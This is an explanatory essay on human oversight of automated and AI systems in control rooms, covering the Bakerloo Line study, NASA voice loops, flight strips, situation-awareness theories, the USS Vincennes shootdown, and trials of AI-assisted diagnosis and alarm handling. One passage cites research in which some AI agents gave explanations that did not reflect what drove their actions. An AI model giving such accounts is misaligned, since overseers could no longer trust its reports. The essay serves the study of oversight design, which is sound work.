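Some of the most useful information in a control room reaches people it was not meant for. Heath and Luff (1991), in *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, studied this in the London Underground's Bakerloo Line control room, using observation, interviews, and audio and video recordings. A line controller manages the gaps between trains, and an information assistant at the same desk makes announcements to passengers. Both work from a paper timetable, which the controller marks with temporary changes when service is disrupted.

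The controller mutters the numbers while reworking the timetable. The assistant hears them, as well as the controller's calls to drivers, and can prepare an announcement without asking what is going on. The assistant also watches for things the controller has missed. In one case, a controller who was on the phone did not notice a crisis on the line. The assistant prompted the controller by glancing rapidly back and forth between the line display and a monitor, without taking over the controller's job.

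A glance like this works only if each person knows what the other is looking at. Heath and Luff therefore warn that giving people separate displays would make them less aware of each other's work. They also found that shared displays are not enough, because a mutter or glance makes sense only to someone who knows what went wrong earlier that day.

NASA's space shuttle mission control achieved something similar between people in different rooms by using voice loops, audio channels that let everyone who selects one hear everything said on it. For *Voice Loops as Coordination Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods observed flight controllers for more than 130 hours, during four missions and 27 simulations. About sixteen controllers sat in a front room with the flight director. Each was responsible for one part of the shuttle's systems or operations and had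 specialists in a back room. A controller typically listened to at least four loops at once but could speak on only one at a time.

During the launch of mission STS-76, a specialist noticed that the hydraulic fluid level was dropping and told the mechanical systems controller over their team's own voice loop. They each estimated the leak and settled on 0.3% to 0.6% a minute. The controller then reported it to the flight director on the main loop, which everyone monitored. The other controllers knew the crew would have to abort the ascent only if the leak reached 1% a minute, so they could tell the launch would continue.

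Many of the other controllers then began listening to the mechanical team's voice loop. The team recommended cutting the mission from seven days to three, and the other controllers soon had to estimate how the shorter mission would affect their own systems. Those who had been listening had already had time to think about this, and the mechanical team didn't have to stop to brief them.

Listening in also helps a controller choose when to interrupt. Controllers listened to a colleague's loop before calling, to judge how busy the colleague was. A colleague who was still too busy to talk could answer "Standby" and carry on.

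Patterson and colleagues compare the loops with an imagined system in which all controllers can open one another's data screens. Controllers would have more data, but they would have to interpret readings from systems they do not know well. On the loops, they hear a specialist's conclusion, such as "there is a leak", and what it means for the mission.

The drawback is that every broadcast is irrelevant to some of the people who hear it. STS-76 used 164 loops, which was manageable because NASA had decided in advance who could speak on each loop and what belonged there. The main loop carried only short, important messages. Some loops stayed silent until a particular kind of failure occurred, so nobody had to set up a new channel in an emergency. The study set out to explain why the loops were successful, so it is better evidence of how they help than of how often controllers miss something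 while listening to four conversations at once.

### When software reorders the aircraft

An artifact is useful for oversight if other people can see it change, if handling it leaves a trace, if it persists across shifts, and if people can follow it without interrupting anyone. Automation can undermine all of these. For example, if an AI tool that manages the landing order moves a flight from third place to fifth, the list on the screen changes without anyone touching a strip.

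Colleagues can see a controller reach across a strip board and move a strip. When software reorders a list of flights, the new list looks as orderly as the old one, so a controller who was watching the radar for ten seconds may not notice the change. Controllers at Maastricht in the Netherlands had this problem with electronic strips that arranged themselves automatically. They told Mackay that this made the strips useless, and in two days she saw only one person look at them, a student taking his qualification test. The tool could leave the flight in its old position and mark the proposed new one until a controller moves it. If changes come too fast for controllers to approve each one, the display could at least keep the old position visible for a minute.

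Software keeps a better written record than people do. It can log the exact time of every change, whereas the Paris controllers wrote as little as possible when traffic became complex. But handling a strip also helps the controller remember, and an automatic log does not replace that. One Maastricht controller found that writing notes by hand helped her remember what she had decided, though she did not always reread them. With an automatic log, an engineer could reconstruct the new landing order later, but the controller responsible for it might never have taken it in.

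The list stays in place between shifts, but it shows only the current order. A paper strip shows the old altitude beside the new one, so a relief controller can see that the aircraft is between two levels. The Paris controllers rarely took more than a minute to survey a new position before directing traffic, which leaves no time to search a log. A short note beside the flight, such as "moved from 3 to 5 at 14:06", would preserve the history the next shift needs. Speech preserves history less well, although NASA could record its voice loops and replay them on request.

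When a controller changes the landing order by radio or phone, people nearby hear the change and often the reason. They can't overhear the tool's calculations, so a colleague who wants to know why it changed the order has to interrupt the controller, who may not know either. Displaying a brief reason, such as "slower aircraft ahead", would help both of them, provided that it is the real cause of the change.

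### Is this a defence of old tools?

Researchers who watch skilled people use a familiar tool will find that it suits them, because those people have had decades to adapt to it. Paper strips can also get lost. A busy student controller once put one in his pocket and forgot where it was, and in a control tower, where controllers sometimes throw strips to each other, one fell to the floor unnoticed. A more serious problem is that a change written only on paper does not reach the computer, so software that predicts conflicts may be using the wrong altitude.

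Mackay warned that attempts to change controllers' practices radically would almost certainly overlook hidden safety factors, perhaps with fatal results. Since then, electronic strips have replaced paper in European control centres for lower airspace. *From Paper Flight Strips to Digital Strip Systems* (Huber, Gramlich and Grundgeiger, 2020) gives greater capacity and safety as the reasons. The change strongly suggests that controllers can work without paper, but it does not prove that the new systems achieved either aim.

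The clearest improvement is that the computer can pass a change on to other positions, and to software that checks for conflicts, as soon as a controller enters it. At Maastricht, an enhanced radar screen also displayed some of the information from the strips. But the centre had removed paper only from its simplest sectors, where aircraft stayed for two to five minutes and controllers could mostly react to what they saw on the radar. In the Paris sectors, aircraft stayed for an average of 25 minutes or more, so controllers had to keep track of more plans.

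Even in these simple sectors, controllers used handwritten notes to replace part of what they had lost. Every Maastricht controller kept a notepad made from the backs of old strips. At the Amsterdam approach centre, which was trying to reduce its use of paper, controllers covered the desks with notes and stuck more to the radar. Mackay's host there told her that controllers never wrote on strips any more, but 80% of the roughly 50 used strips he gave her had writing on them. Improvised notes are a poor substitute for standard markings because a colleague may not be able to read them.

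Designers can deliberately rebuild such functions. Handwriting is an obvious candidate, since Durso and colleagues point out that typing an entry is harder than marking a strip. Three proposals would let people keep working by hand while giving the computer access to what they write. French researchers catalogued the usual markings so that controllers could write them on a screen and the computer could interpret them. Heath and Luff proposed an electronic timetable for the Underground that staff would change with a pen and that would show each change to everyone at once. Mackay wanted to keep the paper strips and let the computer read them.

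In 1992 the London Ambulance Service replaced its paper-based dispatch system with a computerised one and expected its staff to do all the adapting. The change caused chaos until the service went back to paper. *Technology and social interaction* (Heath, Knoblauch and Luff, 2000) recounts that the official inquiry criticised managers for believing that a computer system could by itself change how people work. The inquiry explains why the introduction failed, but it is weaker evidence about paper because it does not isolate how the paper forms had helped dispatchers.

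The voice loops are the best answer to the objection because they are electronic. Controllers choose their channels on a touch screen and adjust the volume of each, and they can still follow a colleague's work without interrupting it. Paper is one way to provide these properties, and it is still sold. Domogala (2024), in *Back to the Future*, found a stand selling paper strips at an air traffic control trade fair in Geneva, where other exhibitors were presenting an AI assistant for resolving conflicts.

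### A shared record of AI decisions

A shared record of the software's recommendations could tell engineers why a controller rejected a route and warn other controllers of the same fault. It would have to appear beside the flight on the screens that controllers and supervisors already use. In the earlier example of the outdated wind estimate, an entry might look like this:

| Part of the record | Example | Who needs it most |
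|---|---|---|
| The recommendation | Send the second aircraft direct to the boundary point, 14:02 | The controller and the relief controller |
| Who accepted or overrode it | Rejected by the controller of sector 4, 14:03 | The supervisor |
| Why | First aircraft is two minutes ahead of its predicted position | Engineers |
| What others should watch | Predicted times near this boundary | Controllers of neighbouring sectors |

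The software can fill in the first two rows, because it produced the recommendation and has a record of who is working at the position. A person has to supply the reason and the warning. The Paris controllers were unwilling to enter data that did not help them control traffic, particularly if it slowed them down, so the interface should let controllers choose a common reason with one touch or write a few words by hand. They will still leave the field blank in busy periods. An engineer should then ask for the reason after the shift, because making the field compulsory would probably produce meaningless answers.

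The warning gives controllers a reason to contribute because it helps their colleagues straight away. It also makes the record useful during the work as well as in later audits. Gaube and colleagues give the example of hospital software that records diagnoses for later audits. Such a log helps the auditor but not a radiologist who is about to encounter the same fault. Each warning also needs an expiry time or a named person who will remove it, or the screens will fill with old ones. Only warnings that affect other people's work should go to everyone, as on NASA's main loop.

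Making decisions visible can also do harm. A record with names may discourage people from overriding the system if they expect managers to hold overrides against them. When a second person must judge the same recommendation independently, the record should stay hidden from them until they have decided.

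## Shared displays and what each team member knows

Putting one record of the software's recommendations on every screen is a small example of what armed forces call a common operational picture, a single display or set of data that everyone in an operation works from. Supporters usually argue that people who see the same thing will understand the situation in the same way. Researchers disagree about whether a team needs this shared understanding, and the answer affects what a designer should put on the control room wall and what on individual desks.

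### Two accounts of team awareness

Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, developed the most widely used model of situation awareness. In her account of teams, each member needs the awareness that their own job requires. When two jobs depend on the same fact, both people need the same correct understanding of it. For example, two neighbouring air traffic controllers must agree on the height at which a flight will cross their boundary, but only one of them needs to know what the pilot asked for ten minutes earlier.

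*Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) examines situation awareness across the whole team and its equipment. In its example, a handheld gas analyser detects a dangerous level of toxic gas. The firefighter carrying it reads the meter and decides to leave the building. The incident commander sees the firefighter pause in the doorway, concludes that the gas threatens the crew and orders everyone back to the vehicles. The crew gets out even though the commander may never learn the reading.

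In this account, awareness is the knowledge that people and devices are using for a task, and each of them holds a different part of it. The parts must be compatible enough for joint action, but they need not be identical. Stanton and his colleagues also observed a training simulator for the control room of a British frigate. There, some crew members identify new contacts, warfare officers rank the threats and assign weapons, and an officer on the bridge can overrule a manoeuvre they consider dangerous. Stanton and his colleagues argue that, because these people have different purposes, designers should not always want them to share one understanding.

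If Endsley is right, a shared display should help to the extent that it shows facts that several jobs depend on, and a team's coordination errors should come mostly from conflicting versions of those facts. If Stanton and his colleagues are right, a shared display has no special value. It helps when it gets a fact to the person who needs it in time, but a few spoken words or a nonverbal cue may do that equally well, and a single view for everyone may not suit anyone.

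Stanton and his colleagues fear that the idea of shared awareness could draw attention to the wrong parts of a task, because team members' knowledge overlaps only briefly. That is a good objection to showing everyone all the information, but in Endsley's account team members need to agree only where their jobs overlap. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley argued that a range of criticisms of her model rested on misreadings of it.

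Researchers disagree more fundamentally about whether a device can have situation awareness at all. *State-of-Science*, a review by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, acknowledges that many find it controversial to credit technology with awareness. *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015) argues that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. Which view an investigator takes can change what they recommend. When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected. The crew did not know why, and did not realise that the aircraft had stalled. An investigator who attributes the failure to the pilots' awareness will probably recommend training, while one who attributes it to the interaction between the autopilot and the pilots will examine what the cockpit displayed. The review sensibly advises choosing the model to suit the problem.

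### When each overseer has half of the evidence

Suppose an AI tool recommends a short cut for a flight across a corner of the neighbouring sector, at 33,000 feet. Ana, who controls the flight, has just heard from the pilot that a fault will keep it at 28,000 feet. Ben, who controls that sector, knows that military aircraft are using the corner up to 29,000 feet this afternoon. Neither fact is in the software. Ana is happy to send the flight along the short cut at 28,000 feet because the corner is normally empty, and Ben is happy with the short cut because the recommendation says 33,000 feet.

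Both overseers have good reason to approve the route even though it is dangerous. Making their checks more independent would not help, because each already judges correctly from what they know.

One remedy is a display that shows Ana and Ben everything. If they enter what they know, both facts will be on it, but so will the details of forty other flights, and someone still has to connect the two facts. Another remedy is conversation, which works if Ana happens to mention the fault. But she has no particular reason to, because she doesn't know about the military aircraft.

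A third possibility is for Ana to enter the new height limit once, which changes the figure beside the flight on Ben's screen from 33,000 to 28,000. Ben will see the problem immediately and refuse the flight, without needing to learn about the fault. Both accounts support this design. For Endsley, the height at the boundary is a fact that both jobs share, and for Stanton and his colleagues, the two views have become compatible.

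The accounts disagree if the software makes the comparison itself and withdraws the route without telling anyone. On the distributed account, the team and its tools were aware of the danger although neither person was. This is not enough for human oversight, because the overseers are there for when the software gets such a comparison wrong, and someone who does not know that a route is dangerous will not override the software.

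### Sharing a room and sharing a screen

In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of a shared display from the effect of being together. Sixteen students worked in pairs. Each pair steered two simulated robots through a computer model of the nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, Austria. One person flew a drone with a radiation sensor, and the other drove a ground robot with an arm.

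Neither robot could complete the mission alone. The drone had to find the active radiation source, and the ground robot had to turn the valve that shut it off. The ground robot then fetched a rescue dummy and carried it to safety. The ground robot's camera had a narrow view, so the drone operator helped guide it. The drone also had to stay close to the ground robot to keep its radio link.

Every pair did this in three arrangements, in random order. In two of them, both people saw the camera feeds from both robots. They sat together in one and apart in the other. In the third, they sat together, but each saw only their own robot's feed and could not see the other's screen.

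| Average result | Together, shared display | Apart, shared display | Together, separate displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to complete the mission | 292.8 seconds | 351.6 seconds | 385.1 seconds |
| Collisions | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Delay when work passed between operators | 6.6 seconds | 11.8 seconds | 17.3 seconds |
| Correct answers about the situation | 91.1% | 80.0% | 69.3% |
| Workload score (higher means more demanding) | 38.2 | 57.7 | 42.0 |
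| Awareness of the partner (questionnaire) | 5.96 | 5.46 | 3.53 |
| Words spoken | 158 | 250 | 299 |

Pairs did best when they shared both a room and a display, but the two seem to help in different ways. Workload depended mainly on the room, rising sharply when partners sat apart. Skin conductance, heart rate and blinking showed the same pattern. Trust also fell when partners sat apart. When partners sat together, separate displays made no significant difference to workload or trust.

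People's awareness of their partner depended mainly on whether they shared a display. It stayed fairly high when they sat apart with a shared display and dropped when they sat together with separate ones. Kenan and colleagues suggest that partners who sit apart have to put everything into words because they can't coordinate through glances and gestures, as partners in the same room can. But the need to talk cannot be the whole reason working apart was more demanding, since pairs with separate displays talked the most and still found the work much easier than pairs who sat apart.

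These results come from only eight pairs of students. The differences in speed and accuracy were statistically significant, but studies this small tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. They can also miss real effects, so the similar workload scores for shared and separate displays don't prove that the display has no effect on workload. No pair worked apart with separate displays, as many real teams do, so the experiment can't show whether losing both the shared location and the shared display does more harm than the two separate losses added together.

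The comparison of displays has another weakness. Only the shared display carried pictures from three fixed cameras, which covered the starting point, the radiation source and the dummy. People with separate displays may therefore have lost some of the 92 seconds because they had less information, rather than because they weren't sharing it. A fairer test would give everyone the fixed cameras and vary only whether they could see their partner's robot.

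The participants were also driving robots by hand, and each pair had only five video feeds to watch. A control room where a dozen people track hundreds of moving objects cannot put everyone's view on one screen this way.

### Guiding a commander's attention

Information on a shared display is useful only if someone looks at it. Two experiments at Texas A&M University tested a way to help people do so. Each participant played a mission commander protecting a convoy crossing hostile territory. Three simulated operators used drones to search for missiles along the route, and the commander could stop the convoy, reroute it, move drones or request more reconnaissance. Three 70-inch screens and a tabletop display showed the information.

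*Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which an eye tracker followed where the commander looked on the main map. If something important happened, such as the loss of a drone, and the commander did not look at it within three seconds, a message or a blinking box appeared. Commanders who had already looked got no cue, which spared them some clutter. The 25 participants, most of them students with some military training, each completed one mission with the cues and one without. Their score out of 100 depended mainly on how much damage the convoy suffered and how long it took.

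Scores were significantly higher with the cues, but only people who did the mission without cues first showed the improvement. Those who had the cues first scored about the same both times. Jei and colleagues suggest that people make better use of the cues once they know the task. A simpler explanation may be that the cues and a first round of practice each raise the score by a similar amount. People who get the cues second would then benefit from both at once, while people who get them first would lose the cues as they gain the practice.

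Nearly nine in ten participants said they had not noticed the cues. This eases the concern that the cues might annoy a busy commander, but it makes it harder to explain how they worked.

The second experiment in *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar, 2026) compared visual cues with the same cues plus a beep and a spoken message. The 35 participants scored about 8.8 points higher with sound, a difference that was barely statistically significant. With sound, they also noticed 64.3% of major events before any cue appeared, compared with 45.8% when the cues were only visual. Perhaps the occasional beep kept them more alert. The experiment had no condition without cues, so it does not confirm the result of the first one.

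Noticing more did not make the commanders act sooner. In the first experiment, they took about as long to decide after an interruption with the cues as without them. In the second, the system also cued commanders who noticed an event but failed to respond, and it gave cues as often with sound as without. The researchers propose that a future version recommend what to do. That might speed up decisions, but it would also give commanders another automated recommendation that they could follow too readily.

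These cues suit a personal screen better than a shared one. On a wall display, a box that blinks because one person has looked away would distract everyone who has already seen the event. A team would need the cues at individual desks or in headsets, so its members would no longer all see the same thing.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) uses the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony to reconstruct the seven minutes between take-off and impact.

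The Vincennes was in a gun battle with small Iranian boats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force shared with airlines. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and US intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. The airliner was 27 minutes late and heading towards the ship. Its pilot did not answer the ship's radio warnings and was probably not listening on the emergency frequency.

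Aegis, the ship's combat system, tracked the flight correctly throughout. It recorded only a civil code from the aircraft's transponder, the device that answers identification signals. Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent civil codes too, so this did not prove that the flight was an airliner. The crew member in charge of identification also had a separate indicator. He had selected the flight as it left the airport at Bandar Abbas, and for almost 90 seconds the indicator kept accepting replies from that area while the airliner flew on. The indicator probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He announced a military code and a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and another crew member labelled the flight "F-14" on the large screen in front of the captain.

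One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge this, and nobody else questioned the label.

Less than half a minute before the captain decided to fire, the crew member who passed on tracking information began calling out that the aircraft was descending, and by the end he was reportedly shouting. The officer who advised the captain on air defence repeated the report without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown a climb. He testified that he "had no reason to doubt them".

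| | What Aegis recorded | What people said aloud | What the captain believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A civil code only | "F-14"; once, "possible COMAIR" | A hostile aircraft, reportedly an F-14 |
| Height | A steady climb, to 12,950 feet when the first missile left | Descending | Descending |
| Path | Inside its air corridor, about three nautical miles from the centre | Leaving its route to attack | Off the line that airliners usually flew, and moving into position to attack |

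The ship's large shared screen could not show the aircraft's height in real time, which was the fact that most clearly contradicted the F-14 theory, but it did show the mistaken label to everyone who looked at it. The captain was also using his screen to follow the boats, so he depended on what his advisers told him about the aircraft.

Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently. Medical experts suggested that the man who reported the descent had, under stress, unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected. The investigators also considered two more ordinary explanations. He may have read out the shrinking distance and his listeners took it for height, or he may have confused the two figures himself.

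Aboard USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, the captain saw the same aircraft climbing and judged it no threat. He based this on how far from his ship it would pass, the lack of military radar signals, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and earlier experience. Some of his crew had identified it as a civil flight. The published timeline, parts of which the Pentagon removed, shows no message passing these judgements to the Vincennes.

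Most of the people around the captain shared the same false understanding of the situation. Endsley's account does not count this as good team awareness, because it requires the shared understanding to be correct. The distributed account locates the failure more directly, since the correct height was on a console a few feet away but did not reach the man with the firing key. On either account, agreement within a team is poor evidence that the team is right, because a survey of that control room a minute before the launch would have found a good deal of agreement.

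Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that the report determined whether the captain fired, given how little time was left and how many other signs seemed hostile. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, wrote that it may have been pivotal. The investigators found no negligence, but they concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis.

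This was the US military's inquiry into its own actions, and it had no access to the airliner's flight recorder. Technicians also could not recover what the captain and his two closest advisers had called up on their own consoles. The tapes are still strong evidence of the aircraft's altitude because they agree with the testimony from the Sides.

The false beliefs about the aircraft persisted after the engagement. In his first public account, Crowe said the aircraft had been diving and was outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

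The investigators recommended showing aircraft altitude on the large screen and making the identification indicator follow the selected aircraft automatically. Crowe also wanted the large screen to show the captain the vital facts separately from everything else. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays. The Navy later set up a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which developed an experimental display for ship commanders. Part of the display listed the evidence for and against an aircraft being a threat, and for Flight 655 the evidence against would have included its steady climb.

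### Separate views of the same data

A design that draws on both accounts keeps a single set of data and gives each role its own view of it. In air traffic control, the shared data would include each flight's position and agreed height, the tool's recommendations and the controllers' responses. Controllers would see their own sector, supervisors the load across all sectors, and engineers the calculations behind a recommendation. When Ana corrects a height, it changes in every view that shows it, but Ben does not have to search through her forty flights to find it.

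The people who would use such displays seem to want something similar. Kenan and colleagues based their interface on interviews with nuclear workers, who asked for information the whole team could access and for details of their own jobs without distraction.

When team members can adjust their own displays, they may talk to each other while looking at different things. If a supervisor and a controller sort their lists differently, "the second aircraft" means one flight to the supervisor and another to the controller. If the controller has filtered out high-altitude traffic, the supervisor may assume that the controller has seen a flight that is not on the controller's screen. These mismatches are hard to notice because each view is correct.

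Even a label that looks unambiguous can come to refer to something else. In the Vincennes's system, Flight 655 first had the track number 4474, which changed to 4131 as it approached. When an operator called up 4474 about two minutes before the launch, the system returned a different aircraft, 110 nautical miles away. The investigators did not count this among the causes, but an operator who used the old number to check Flight 655's altitude could easily have been given the other aircraft's.

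Designers can reduce these mismatches by keeping a few things identical in every view, above all each flight's name, its agreed height and whether the tool is switched on. A flight's name should never change or pass to another flight during a shift. Each screen should show when a filter is hiding something. A button that opens a colleague's view would help two people who misunderstand each other. People who depend on each other from minute to minute, like the drone and robot operators, probably need part of their partner's view on screen all the time. Over a voice loop, controllers can name the flight and the height instead of saying "that one".

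When displays share the same data, a wrong entry also appears on every screen at once, as happened with the F-14 label. Each entry should therefore show its origin. "F-14, from one code reading at 06:50, not repeated" takes up more room than "F-14", but it gives the next person a reason to check.

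## What the automated system must show and let people change

Showing where each entry came from helps people judge that entry. Overseers also need to know whether the system that produced it is working normally, what the system will do next and how they can change what it does.

### Observability, predictability and directability

Observability is how well people can see what the automated system is doing, why, and how near it is to its limits. Predictability is how well they can tell what it will do next and plan their own actions around it. Directability is how much they can change what it does while it is working.

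These ideas come from research that treats automation as a member of a team. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argue that designers must build in observability and directability from the start. They say people need to see what the machine is doing in relation to the process it works on. An air traffic controller can better decide whether to wait if the system displays "recalculating because the first aircraft is two minutes ahead" instead of just "recalculating".

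Christoffersen and Woods also want people to be able to redirect the machine fluently, which takes more than a stop button. If a controller can only accept a route, reject it or switch the tool off, a nearly right route is as much work as a bad one. The tool remains useful if the controller can mark a storm as closed airspace and get a new route a second later.

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* gives an everyday example of predictability. A driver in difficulty turns on the emergency blinkers to warn others that the car may not behave as they expect. The blinkers do not show what is wrong, but other drivers know to keep their distance. An automated system needs a similar signal for when people should stop relying on it.

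### Working out what to show

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, offer a method for turning these properties into interface requirements. They start from interdependence because they want robots to work less like remote-controlled tools or isolated machines and more like teammates who depend on one another. Slides by IHMC (2017), the Florida research institute where several of these researchers worked, define interdependence as the complementary relationships that people and machines use to manage their dependencies. Some dependencies are required, because one party cannot do its part without the other. Others are opportunistic, where one party could manage alone but does better with help.

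The designer splits a task into parts and asks who can do each part and who could help. The next step is to work out what each of them must be able to see, predict or direct for that help to work. For the controller's route-finding tool, the result might look like this:

| Part of the task | Who does it | Who can help | What the interface needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the flight paths | The tool | The controller, who hears from pilots | Observability: the wind estimate and its age. Directability: a way to correct it |
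| Compute a new route | The tool | The controller, who knows of closed airspace | Predictability: the whole route, before it takes effect. Directability: a way to rule out an area |
| Give the route to the pilot | The controller | The tool, which can warn if the route is no longer clear | Observability for the tool: an entry showing what the pilot agreed to |
| Check that the gap is opening | The controller | The tool, which can compare the gap with its prediction | Predictability: the gap expected in one minute, beside the actual one |

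The controller's help with the wind estimate is an opportunistic dependency, because the tool will produce a route without it. A designer who overlooked this dependency might leave the estimate hidden in the software, and the controller could then only reject one bad route after another. The third row shows a required dependency, because the tool cannot communicate with the pilot. If the controller agrees on a different height with the pilot by radio and does not enter it, the tool's next prediction will start from the wrong height.

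The table also gives the designer a reason to leave things out. Nobody needs the tool's full calculation while the aircraft are in the air, so it can stay in the engineers' log. However, the table can contain only dependencies the designer knows about. The Sepsis Watch team did not foresee the nurses' chart reviews, so a table drawn up before the launch would have left them out. Designers should probably revise the table with the staff after some weeks of use.

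### Why an explanation is not enough

An explanation gives the reason for one output, but it may not show that the system is near its limits. Suppose the tool recommends slowing a flight and displays "slower aircraft ahead". The reason is correct, but the wind data stopped updating 40 minutes ago and nothing on the screen shows this. Displaying "wind data 40 minutes old" would give the controller a good reason to check the recommendation, even though it wouldn't explain it.

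Explanations can also be wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which some AI agents gave reasons that did not reflect what had driven their actions. (AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out many steps by themselves.) Mitchell and her colleagues add that explanations can increase misplaced trust, because people rarely study them in detail.

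Warnings about limits can fail because a faulty system may not detect that it is faulty, so some evidence of those limits should come from outside the model. An interface could show the age of the input data, how far today's conditions differ from those in the tests, and how often controllers have recently overridden the tool.

### A heart-sound classifier that got steadily worse

A trial with medical staff shows what can happen when a system fails without an on-screen warning. In Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 people classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The participants are called physicians in the paper, although 18 were final-year medical students. All 48 learned at the start that the system had been 96% accurate in testing.

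The researchers had set the system's recommendations in advance. They were correct for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the screen also showed a picture of the sound from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

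Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they classified the sound. The other half had to give their own answer and rate their confidence in it before they saw the recommendation, and could then change their answer. Psychologists call this second procedure cognitive forcing. People who already have an answer are supposed to weigh the machine's answer as evidence instead of starting from it. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to help, but in the last block the people who answered first scored 52%, and those who saw the recommendation first scored 65%.

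There were only two possible answers and the system was always wrong in that block, so anyone who made a mistake had ended up agreeing with it. People who had formed their own view ended up agreeing with the system 48% of the time. Their first answers were more accurate than their final ones and had not become significantly less accurate during the session. They could still judge the sounds, but they gave up correct answers after seeing a wrong recommendation.

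This may be because participants seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the system as disagreements became more frequent. Their rated confidence in their first answers had dropped significantly by the third block, while their trust in the system dropped significantly only by the fourth. The advertised 96% may have encouraged this. Forming a view first can stop people from copying a recommendation without thinking, but it does not help them decide who is right when they disagree with the system.

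This analysis of confidence and trust was exploratory, so its explanation is plausible but not established. The trial is also a limited model of hospital work, because real systems seldom fall to zero accuracy within 40 cases and participants had no other information about the patient's condition. The wrong recommendations and the mismatched pictures appeared in the same block, so the trial cannot separate their effects. An earlier experiment cited by Schlicker and colleagues found that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI, and one trial does not overturn that result.

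The physicians' first answers stayed about as accurate as before while the system got worse, so they must have disagreed with the system's answers more and more often. An engineer comparing the two across many physicians could still have seen the failure that most physicians missed. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers, who can monitor many cases at once, are better placed to detect such malfunctions than a physician treating patients under time pressure.

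### Does more information overload people?

Limits, predictions and the age of the data take up screen space, and a busy operator may not have time to read them. In industrial plants, this problem is called an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. The usual remedy is alarm rationalisation, which means removing alarms that need no action and ranking the rest by importance.

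*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared this remedy with others in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, were split into four groups of 23. The first group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second had rationalised alarms, the third also had its procedures on screen, and the fourth had AI support as well. The AI detected a fault early, described its possible consequences and gave a shortened list of recovery steps.

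Each participant dealt with three faults. Two affected the pressure in a methanol tank and set off few alarms. The third caused an alarm flood, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. The analysis covers 87 people.

With the two easier faults, people with AI support reacted and recovered faster than those who had only rationalised alarms and on-screen procedures, and the plant set off fewer alarms. With the third fault, an alarm flood, the only significant difference was that people with AI support acknowledged more alarms. The AI did not significantly change how often people failed with any of the three faults. Its main benefit was speed, but reaction time did not predict who would fail.

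Rationalised alarms did make a difference in the flood. People who had them failed significantly less often than people with ordinary alarms, although the plant set off about as many alarms in both groups. This is one of nearly a hundred comparisons in the study, and a few of those would look significant by chance. The researchers also used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success in the flood:

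| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Rationalised alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Rationalised alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| The same, with AI support | 31% | 45% |

Both models rank the group with ordinary alarms last, but they rank the other three groups in opposite orders. The study therefore provides some support for rationalising alarms, but it doesn't clearly show whether AI support helps or hurts during an alarm flood.

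The number of alarms was among the best predictors of failure in both models. This does not prove that alarms cause errors, because a wrong action by the operator sets off more alarms. But the finding fits the experience at Duke, where staff cancelled most of the alerts from the system that preceded Sepsis Watch.

The overload objection is therefore right about the amount of information, but it is not an argument against observability. If the reading that shows a system is near its limits is one of sixty in a list, the operator has the data but will probably not see it in time. A designer can keep a few such readings always visible, use alarms only where the operator has an action to take, and let people open the rest when they need it.

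### What overseers ask for

Two studies asked people who oversee AI what would help them. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people who had marked students' work took part in four workshops. They had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers marked by an AI system, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

Most participants began by marking every answer again and comparing their mark with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt bored or useless. One participant blamed the layout, which looked so much like an ordinary exam that it brought back "old habits".

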